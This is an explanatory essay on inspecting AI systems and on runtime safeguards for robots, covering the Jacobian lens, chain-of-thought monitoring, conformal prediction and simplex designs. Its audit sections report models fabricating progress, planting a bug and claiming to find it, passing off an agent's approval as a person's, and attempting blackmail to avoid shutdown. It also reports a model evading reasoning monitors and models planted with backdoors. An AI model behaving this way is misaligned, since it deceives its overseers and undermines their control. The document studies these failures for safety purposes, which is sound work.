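Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a quicker method, the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at any point into a short list of words. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activations h at one position t in the text would alter the model's final activations there and at later positions t′. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

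$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activations would tend to make the model output at some point. The averaging in $J_\ell$ separates this general tendency from what comes next in a particular prompt.

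In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the output.

Such a list might accompany the model's reasoning without affecting it, so the researchers also changed the model's activations. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer". After they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model reported that it had thought of rugby. They then split the activations for each concept into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. The lens therefore picks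 out a small share of the activity that strongly influences what the model reports. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, which is a useful but limited outside check.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the researchers asked the model for the next word of a passage set in the past, it chose the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked when the events took place. An agent could presumably act on a customer's nationality without the nationality appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. The lens can also only show concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, and its output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable.

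### Audits before a release

Anthropic has used the lens to examine incidents from its own safety tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report published with the model) describes one in which an auditing program returned fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these results out of its answer and reported made-up progress. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it was treating them as text planted to manipulate it. That would explain why it left them out, but it was still wrong to invent progress.

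The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found more worrying incidents. In one, the model was asked to find a bug in a codebase, failed, then inserted one and claimed to have discovered it. The lens showed "panic" when the model went from searching for a bug to fabricating one, and "fake" as it began to add the bug. In another incident, the model had a subordinate agent approve an action, then treated the approval as if it came from a person. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud". A firm that requires a person to approve large payments would want to know if its agent did this.

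In these incidents the conduct was visible in the transcript, so the lens mainly provided evidence that the model was not making an innocent mistake. But "fake" and "fraud" appeared both when Opus 4.5 encountered someone else's trick and when Opus 4.6 carried out its own, so an auditor cannot tell from the words alone who is deceiving whom.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the model avoided blackmail in a safety test partly because it recognised the test. The model was put in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, which would normally support a rate below 1.7 per cent by the zero-failure bound. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign of evaluation awareness. When the researchers removed the patterns for 28 such words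 and word fragments, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent. In most of the edited runs, it still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong. The 7 per cent figure does not estimate how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real office, because the scenario used only six prompts and editing activations puts the model in an unnatural state.

The case studies don't show whether the lens readings influenced Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or what reading would have prevented the release. Such an audit can inform people, but a model can fail it only if a limit is set beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. That evaluation is more clearly tied to deployment decisions, although OpenAI does not present it as an inspection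 of activations.

### What written reasoning can establish

Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that led to the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour they are worried about. If an agent writes "I'll split this payment so that nobody has to approve it", a reader can detect the attempt to avoid approval even if the rest of the reasoning is inaccurate. People who build high-stakes systems often assume that the reasoning is faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 papers that build written reasoning ("chain of thought", or CoT) into a model or its training data. About a quarter of them treated CoT as a way of making the model interpretable, but the share was higher among papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27) and medical AI (16 of 42).

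Examining a model's activations is one way to check whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model worked backwards from a target answer, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it, but its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have used a simpler test, which needs no access to activations. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it, and they count how often it does. Anthropic's 2025 work found that models' reasoning can be unfaithful, in the sense that it leaves out a hint that affected the answer.

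Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this test counts incomplete accounts as false ones. Any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a network. In some of the models they studied, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the reasoning that the hint test had flagged. Models also mentioned the hint more often when given more room to write, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. This helps developers who can allow longer reasoning, but someone reading an existing log still will not learn that a line at the foot of an invoice changed the payee if the reasoning left it out, for whatever reason.

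METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether a model's written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor it in practice, and reports experiments suggesting that it might. METR treats written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need the scratchpad for a long and complicated scheme. On this view, the hint test makes written reasoning look least reliable in the cases where a monitor needs it least. The argument weakens as models become able to do more without writing.

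OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra is evidence that this kind of monitoring can get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI said Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI added that the findings came largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests. OpenAI released the model anyway, and monitors all outside use that involves tools.

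The decrease makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI programmers' use of the company's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it, so halving either would halve the flags. At least part of the improvement is probably real, because monitors have access to an agent's actions as well as its reasoning and Astra also did better in OpenAI's separate tests, but the flag counts alone can't show how much.

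Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several safety researchers told the magazine that this had not necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until no readable steps remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo.

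### How much a clean inspection is worth

Suppose an auditor believes there is a probability p that an agent has a particular hidden fault. An inspection method raises an alarm for a share d of agents that have the fault (its detection rate) and for a share f of agents that don't (its false-alarm rate). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault after an inspection without an alarm is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{no alarm})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

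The table starts from a 10 per cent probability that the fault is present. The rates are invented because nobody has established the real ones for language-model agents.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of a fault after an alarm | Probability of a fault after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 5% | 36% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 0.5% | 85% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

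If an inspection method detects a fault 80 per cent of the time when it is present, a clean result lowers the auditor's estimate of the probability of that fault by about three-quarters, compared with less than a fifth if the detection rate is 25 per cent. If the method raises alarms equally often with and without the fault, neither an alarm nor a clean result is evidence of whether the fault is present.

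A method that often misses faults can still be good at showing that one exists, because an auditor can check its alarms by reading the transcript, or by editing the suspicious activations to see whether the behaviour changes. If these checks cut the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent, the probability of a fault is 85 per cent after a confirmed alarm, compared with 36 per cent after an unchecked one. The probability of a fault after a clean inspection falls only from 8.1 to 7.7 per cent, because it depends almost entirely on the faults that the method misses. A clean inspection also gives the auditor nothing specific to follow up.

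Researchers can measure a method's detection rate by planting faults in models and counting how many the method finds. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two such models. Training had taught one to cheat on coding tasks, and the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" when that model began to answer ordinary coding requests. The other, from earlier auditing research, had a hidden aim of pleasing its scoring system. In that model, the lens showed "reward" and "bias", even on a question about multiplication. Neither signal appeared in comparison models without the planted fault, apart from a negligible trace in the coding comparison.

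Two successes out of two are encouraging, but a method that detects 22 per cent of faults would get that result one time in twenty. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detection rate is at least 80 per cent, researchers would need 14 successes in a row on independently planted faults, and to show that it is at least 99 per cent they would need 299. They would also have to run the test blind, whereas Gurnee and colleagues knew what was hidden in each model when they chose which words to count. Accidental faults may also leave fainter traces than planted ones.

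The same two models show how easily an inspection can miss a problem. The cheating model gave no signal on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who sampled only ordinary conversation would have found nothing. In the other model, the newer lens showed both "reward" and "bias" at places where the logit lens, an older tool that doesn't correct for differences between layers, showed neither, so an auditor working a year earlier might have used the older tool and passed the model.

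### Nanda's case against relying on inspection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI is kept out of many financial and safety-critical uses because people can't see how it reaches decisions. He hopes that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, will change this. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, once thought it was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing would provide such safeguards for systems far more capable than people unless research changed fundamentally.

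The usual argument for inspection is that a deceptive system can tell its testers whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to disguise its computation. Nanda replied that inspection has equally deep problems. The tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is really computing to measure their progress against. Besides its clean mechanisms, a model seems to contain many special cases and half-learned habits. He guessed that deception would involve the clean mechanisms but was not sure. A capable system might even learn to arrange its activations so that a particular tool could not read them. To rule out deception, researchers would also have to know how much of the model they must understand, whether 90 per cent or 99.99. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI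 systems are thinking.

Nanda still wants the research to continue. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which work and take little compute, and that developers need a portfolio of methods. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's earlier work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where adding a pattern to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

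Combining inspection methods catches more faults only if the methods miss different ones. Suppose people reading an agent's written reasoning catch 60 per cent of faults. Adding probes that catch half of the rest reduces the share missed from 40 to 20 per cent, but adding probes that catch only faults the readers also catch leaves it at 40 per cent. Measuring each method's detection rate separately would not distinguish these cases, so researchers need to test both methods on the same planted faults.

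One reply to Nanda is that inspection may be necessary even if it is unreliable. If a safe model and a dangerous one behave identically in every test, only evidence from inside the models could distinguish them. This argument is valid, but it gives no reason to expect the internal evidence to be good enough.

Another reply is that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out anything undetected in the rest. Sceptics answered that existing explanations address only tiny parts of models, and account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even those. Nanda worried that many small pieces, each sensible on its own, might still combine into something unexpected.

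A more modest proposal is to use inspection only to track whether deception rises or falls from one generation of models to the next. This requires much weaker evidence than proving that a model never deceives. But the comparison works only if inspection catches the same share of deception in each generation, and Astra's reduced monitorability shows that it may not.

Nanda had recommended written reasoning as an easier place to start, but other researchers thought he was too hopeful about it. They expect that the models most in need of control may reason in activations that no monitor can read. Much of their work on controlling untrusted models therefore assumes that the monitor cannot use written reasoning, and relies on restricting what the agent can do.

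## Monitors, limits and human checks while the system runs

A runtime safeguard is a monitor, limit or fallback outside the model that acts while the system runs. Some safeguards, such as the fence around a warehouse robot, work without any information about the model.

A robot that works among people has no fence around it, so a safeguard has to check its actions before the motors carry them out. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of a company called STATE16, lists four things to establish first: that the machine's picture of its surroundings is reliable, that the action is physically feasible, that it follows the rules of the task and place, and that someone could later reconstruct the decision. The safeguard can then allow the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or refer it to a person. The review is mainly concerned with silent failure,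 in which a machine acts confidently on a wrong picture of the world and no component reports an error.

### Confidence, calibration and safety

Many robot models give each possible movement a probability, and the robot makes the most probable one. This probability scores the movement relative to the alternatives, but it doesn't measure how likely the task is to succeed. A robot can also complete a task unsafely, for example by delivering a cup of tea but scalding somebody on the way.

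Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the robot actually succeeds:

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c$$

Suppose a robot reports 90 per cent confidence in 100 trials and succeeds in 75, then reports 60 per cent in another 100 and succeeds in 55. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so its average calibration error is 10 points. Engineers can often reduce this error without retraining the model by fitting a curve that maps reported confidence to observed success rates.

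In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) measured calibration, or how well confidence matches the actual success rate, in four robot models, all in simulation. They averaged the probabilities of the chosen movements into one confidence figure and compared it with the outcomes of 500 trials for each set of tasks. OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. Late in a failed trial, the model could still give its next movement a high probability even after the task had become impossible. Rewording the instruction in 20 ways and averaging the results cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40 per cent.

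Zollo and Zemel also tried a simple stopping rule on the task of putting a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would halt if its confidence was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task and its gripper was near an object. In one trial, this would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. In another, it would have interrupted a grasp that went on to succeed. They present the rule as an illustration and did not validate it for use.

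A robot's confidence figure can be well calibrated and still be no use for deciding when to stop it. A robot that succeeds in 80 per cent of trials and reports 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the figure is the same for the trials that fail as for those that succeed. Checking that high confidence is justified also takes as many trials without a failure as checking that a failure rate is low.

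### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A monitor can also check for situations unlike those the robot has encountered. Engineers record sensor readings or a model's activations during normal operation, choose how to measure the distance between new data and those records, and set a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. *VLAConf* (2026) scores how closely a robot model's internal features resemble those from successful demonstrations, then calibrates the score against recorded outcomes to give a probability of success.

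*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies a threshold of this kind to a two-armed robot. The method takes the highest smoothed anomaly score from each normal run and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of normal runs will exceed it. It needs no examples of failure, which are rare and expensive to collect. But the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so an operator still has to test how many real failures the monitor catches. The paper acknowledges that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings can invalidate even the false-alarm guarantee.

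Detecting a hazard helps only if the machine then responds correctly. Waymo's software detected the water on the flooded road in San Antonio, but the car drove in anyway. Familiar scenes can also be dangerous. A robot that has handled thousands of mugs may have no sign that the next one contains acid.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities, calibrated or not, into a set of options that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. A robot using this method acts if the set contains one option and asks for help if it contains several.

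The method starts with past cases in which people have marked the correct action. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. Suppose there are nine cases with these scores:

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

For n cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

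and the brackets mean rounding up. For a target of 80 per cent, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.70. The robot therefore keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

Someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and 0.10 to anything else. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities had been 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it would have gone ahead with the plastic bowl.

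The guarantee is

$$P(\text{correct option is in the set})\geq 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds because the new case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores, so it has at least an eight in ten chance of falling at or below the eighth. This is true even if the model is badly miscalibrated, though a worse model produces larger sets and more questions.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. Distribution shift can break this assumption. In a dim kitchen, the correct option might score above 0.70 in four cases out of ten, so the set would contain it only 60 per cent of the time. The calculation would not reveal the change.

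Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across requests. If five requests in every 100 involve hot oil, a robot could leave the right action out of the set in all five and still meet a 95 per cent target. Strict targets also need many examples. With n labelled cases, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without including every option is 1/(n+1), so a rate of one in 100,000 requires 99,999 cases.

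### Robots that ask, and their successors

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, had the model write four possible next steps, added "an option not listed here", and used the model's probabilities for the five answers. They calibrated it on 400 examples and tightened the threshold in case those examples were unrepresentative. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by its worst step, because a robot's early actions affect what it sees later.

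In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a real robot arm, the target success rate was 75 per cent. The plans were right in 76 per cent of trials, and the arm completed the task in 74 per cent. The robot asked a person for help at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. Without help, it completed the task in 38 per cent of trials, so much of the success came from the person.

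A second experiment used a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85 per cent. The robot chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of tasks. The guarantee covered only the choice of plan. It assumed that the robot could carry out the plan, that the text given to the model described the scene correctly, and that the person answered faithfully. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards answers labelled D and E, the plans still met the target, but the robot needed help 86 per cent of the time instead of 67.

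Later work tried to relax the assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. *LBAP* (2024) added a check on whether each proposed action was feasible. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) went further and gave the robot three possible responses. The system samples ten possible sequences of movements, uses a second model to predict the result of each, and has a vision-language model choose among written descriptions of those results or answer "none of the above". If one result is acceptable, the robot acts, and if several are, it asks a question. If "none of the above" is the only acceptable answer, a person takes control and demonstrates the correct movement, which is used for later training.

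When a robot had to place a cup in one of two bins, choosing movements without calibration improved success by 45 per cent for clear instructions but only 15 per cent for ambiguous ones, because the model was overconfident. Adding calibration and questions improved success on the ambiguous instructions by another 15 per cent. The tests had only 40 cases. If the set of options includes the right one in 34 of 40 cases, exactly the 85 per cent target, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 94 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that the written descriptions match what would really happen, so a wrong prediction could still lead to a confident mistake. Yuan and colleagues recalibrated the system after the robot learned from corrections, because its new behaviour changed the cases it would meet.

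Navigation is a harder test because one wrong turn changes everything the robot sees afterwards. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) first treated each step of a route as a separate case. For DUET, a model that follows written directions through simulated buildings, coverage was then 85 per cent against a target of 90 per cent, and 61 per cent against a target of 70 per cent. They instead took one score from each route, based on its worst step. When they drew the calibration and test routes at random from the same pool, the sets contained the correct action at every step of a route almost exactly as often as the target required. When they calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones, five of the six combinations of model and task missed this whole-route target. The average coverage of individual steps still exceeded its own, easier target, but the sets had grown, and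 DUET's contained nearly seven actions on average at the 90 per cent target.

They then simulated a helper who always knew the right way. The more readily DUET asked, the more often it arrived.

| When the robot asked for help | Share of decisions referred | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions in the set | 32.3% | 91.1% |
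| More than 1 action in the set | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Feliren and colleagues obtained these results with a perfect helper and did not test any people. Help also takes the robot to places it wouldn't have reached alone, so the original coverage result does not apply to the assisted routes. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem among robots that move around one another. If engineers widen the safety margins to account for measured errors, the robots move differently, which can change the errors and invalidate the guarantee. The method therefore adds an allowance for the shift that the wider margins cause. *CPNav* (2026) uses calibrated sets to control a robot's search for an object in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas earlier methods mostly decided only when to stop looking.

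### A simple controller behind a complex one

A robot that asks for help still relies on the model's own probabilities, whereas an independent limit uses measurements of the machine and its surroundings. In the simplex arrangement, a complex controller runs the system while a monitor measures how close the system is to an unsafe state. If it gets too close, a switch transfers control to a simple controller that engineers have verified and that is used only to bring the system to safety. In *GURU*, a paper about their own company's control software, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Lui Sha's work in 2001 and describe its later use in aircraft and spacecraft.

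The case for safety then rests on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, so the complex one can be a neural network that nobody understands. But the monitor has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. For a robot that can stop, Or gives the distance it needs as

$$d_{\text{stop}}=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}+d_{\text{margin}}$$

where v is speed, τ is the delay before braking starts, a is the braking rate and the last term is a safety margin. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, needs 0.95 metres. If a pallet blocks its view and it can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it must not continue at that speed, however confident the model is. Slowing to 1 metre per second would be enough, because it would then need only 0.76 metres.

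Small design choices can use up this margin. If the monitor checks only every half second, the robot may travel another 0.6 metres between checks, so it needs 1.55 metres of clear floor. Doubling the speed to 2.4 metres per second raises the basic stopping distance from 0.95 to 2.6 metres. A wider margin protects against errors in these measurements but also makes the robot stop more often when nothing is wrong, which may lead staff to switch the monitor off.

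The monitor therefore has to measure speed, distance and braking ability, account for the possible error in each measurement, and detect when a measurement is out of date. In Or's example, an old map shows a clear aisle where a pallet now stands. The instruction is harmless and the speed is within limits, so every check that relies on the map passes and the robot hits the pallet. A separate laser scanner could prevent the collision, but a second program reading the same map would miss the pallet too.

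Grosvenor and colleagues make the same point about software. Experience with digital controls in nuclear plants shows that backups fail together mainly because identical copies share the same faults, so the usual defence is to build the backup differently. A model's confidence in its own action isn't an independent check, because it comes from the same model.

### When stopping is not safe

A simplex design needs a safe state that the backup controller can bring the system to. A warehouse robot can usually stop, and an operator can often halt a trading program, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land. Whether a car can stop safely depends on the road. Stopping in a quiet street may cause only annoyance, but a car that stops in a live motorway lane becomes an obstacle for traffic approaching at 70 mph.

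Al-Refai and colleagues note that ISO 21448, the carmakers' standard for functions that are badly specified or inadequate, emphasises detecting when a vehicle has left its operating domain and triggering a safe fallback. Each fallback depends on some part of the car still working. To pull over, a car has to detect the hard shoulder and any cyclist on it. Continuing slowly requires working steering and at least some view of the road, while stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes. If the cameras have failed, pulling over may be the most dangerous option, even though it would be the safest for a fully working car.

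The wrong fallback can itself injure someone. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but here the car should have located the pedestrian before moving. Cruise recalled its fleet to change how the cars respond after a collision.

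If no single manoeuvre is always safe, the monitor has to act while a safe one is still available. A car about to enter a long tunnel with no shoulder can still turn off before the entrance. Once inside, it may need to drive out before it can stop safely. The operator can require a second set of sensors and brakes for such roads, or exclude them from the operating domain. A fallback that is reasonable for one vehicle can also cause problems when many vehicles in a fleet use it at once. During the San Francisco power cut, so many Waymos waited at dark traffic signals for a remote assistant that they blocked the streets.

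### Two channels, one of which may be perfect

Suppose a complex system fails once in 1,000 demands, and a simpler backup that can also bring it to safety fails once in 100. If the two fail independently, their failure rates can be multiplied, so both would fail together once in 100,000 demands. In practice, the same difficult cases, such as fog, may cause both to fail, and they could then fail together as often as once in 1,000 demands.

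Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way around this in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Instead of asking how often B fails, they ask how likely it is that B contains any fault that could make it fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

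$$P(\text{system fails})\leq P(A\text{ fails})\times P(B\text{ is imperfect})$$

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 probability that B is imperfect, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

This multiplication is easier to justify because B's design fixes whether B is perfect. Fog, for example, can make A fail without introducing a fault into B. The result is also conservative because the calculation assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

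This greatly reduces the testing needed. By the zero-failure bound, showing that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, while showing that the whole system fails no more than once in 100,000 would take about 300,000. The figure for B has to come from inspection and proof, which are feasible only if B is small. A rule that brakes when a laser measures too little clear distance might be small enough, but a second neural network almost certainly would not be.

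The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can bring the system to a safe state on its own. If no safe state exists, a perfect B can't provide one.
- The demands used to measure A's failure rate resemble those it will meet in use.
- B is perfect for everything the operating domain can present. A braking rule that follows its specification exactly is still imperfect in this sense if the specification forgot about ice. Breakdowns of B's hardware need a separate allowance.
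- The assessor's two figures do not share a mistake. If both came from the same misunderstanding of the task, they could be wrong together.

Littlewood and Rushby account for a mistake shared by both channels by adding a probability that the whole argument fails. If that probability is one in 10,000, the bound rises from one in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, improving either channel therefore lowers the bound little, and it is more useful to look for assumptions that both channels share.

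They also analysed cases where the simple channel acts when it shouldn't. An unnecessary shutdown of a nuclear reactor mostly costs money, but a car that brakes hard on an empty motorway may cause the crash that the safeguard was meant to prevent. The product above does not cover these failures, so they need a separate limit.

The arrangement remains useful under distribution shift. If A moves to a new city and its failure rate rises to one in 50, the bound becomes one in 5,000, provided B's specification still fits. That is twenty times higher than before, but still a hundred times lower than A's own failure rate.

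### Checking a route before it goes to Mars

A person can also serve as a check, and this works especially well when the plan can wait for review. A signal from Earth can take about twenty minutes to reach NASA's Perseverance rover, so live steering is impossible. JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, reports in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that human drivers have planned rover routes for 28 years. They mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions.

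Anthropic's Claude models did this planning for drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

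JPL says the route was created without input from human route planners and mentions no human changes to it. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. The two accounts are compatible if JPL means only the original route. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the drivers the sand ripples on both sides more clearly, so they divided the route more finely. This change matters for judging human review as a safeguard, because the reviewers improved the plan using information that the planner lacked. A simulation based only on the orbital data might also have missed the ripples.

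The rover's onboard navigation system, ENav, added a further layer of protection. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how ENav builds a map from pairs of camera images and finds a path that is safe given the shape of the ground. ENav has driven most of Perseverance's journey, but level sand can still trap a wheel. The earlier rover Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got free.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of how reliable Claude's planning is. The trial was reasonable because engineers checked each plan, without time pressure, using a simulator and photographs the model had not seen. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect such planning to halve the time they spend on routes. If the number of drives then grows and people plan fewer routes themselves, reviewers will have less time to check each plan and less practice at spotting a bad one.

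### Why live supervision weakens

Most robots on Earth act too quickly for anyone to review their plans in this way. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop if a computer starts braking after a quarter of a second. If a supervisor needs two and a half seconds to understand the situation and take over, the car needs about 67 metres. With a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, the car would stop in time only if the computer did the braking.

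A different problem arises when robots refer too many decisions to a person. Suppose one person supports 20 robots, each of which makes a decision every 30 seconds. If the robots refer 32.3 per cent of their decisions, as DUET did when it completed 91.1 per cent of its routes, the person receives about 775 questions an hour and has under five seconds for each. At a referral rate of 6.4 per cent, the person would have 23 seconds for each question, but DUET completed only 76.9 per cent of its routes at that rate. Both completion rates also assume that every answer is right, and people in a hurry will make mistakes. When a Waymo in Austin asked a remote assistant whether it was facing a school bus with active signals, the assistant wrongly answered no.

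Attention also falls when little happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with this kind of watching and with the hardest interventions, while taking away the daily practice that would prepare them to intervene.

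People are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. If robot supervisors behaved similarly, an operator who tested them with many planted faults would overestimate how many they would catch at work. Making the robot safer would also help less than expected. Cutting unsafe actions from 50 per cent of all actions to 1 per cent would be a 50-fold reduction, but those the supervisor missed would fall from 3.5 per cent of all actions to 0.3 per cent, which is only about a 12-fold reduction.

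People can also become less watchful of a machine because it is reliable. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in a flight simulator in 1993. Their volunteers flew by hand and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. Volunteers whose system had been consistently reliable noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system's reliability had varied.

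The same weakness contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not classify her correctly or predict her path. The person in the driver's seat, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB found that Uber had not done enough to counter "automation complacency". Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, which removed a simple automatic check and left a person as the last safeguard.

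Supervisors therefore can't take the place of channel B in Littlewood and Rushby's argument. Nobody can claim that a person is probably perfect, and a person's attention depends on how the machine has performed so far. An operator can still measure and support that attention. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine, which gives the screeners something to find and lets managers count how many are missed. Operators of robots could likewise plant unsafe plans among those a supervisor reviews, provided a separate control stops the robot from carrying out any that the supervisor approves.

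## AI agents in trading, payments and lending

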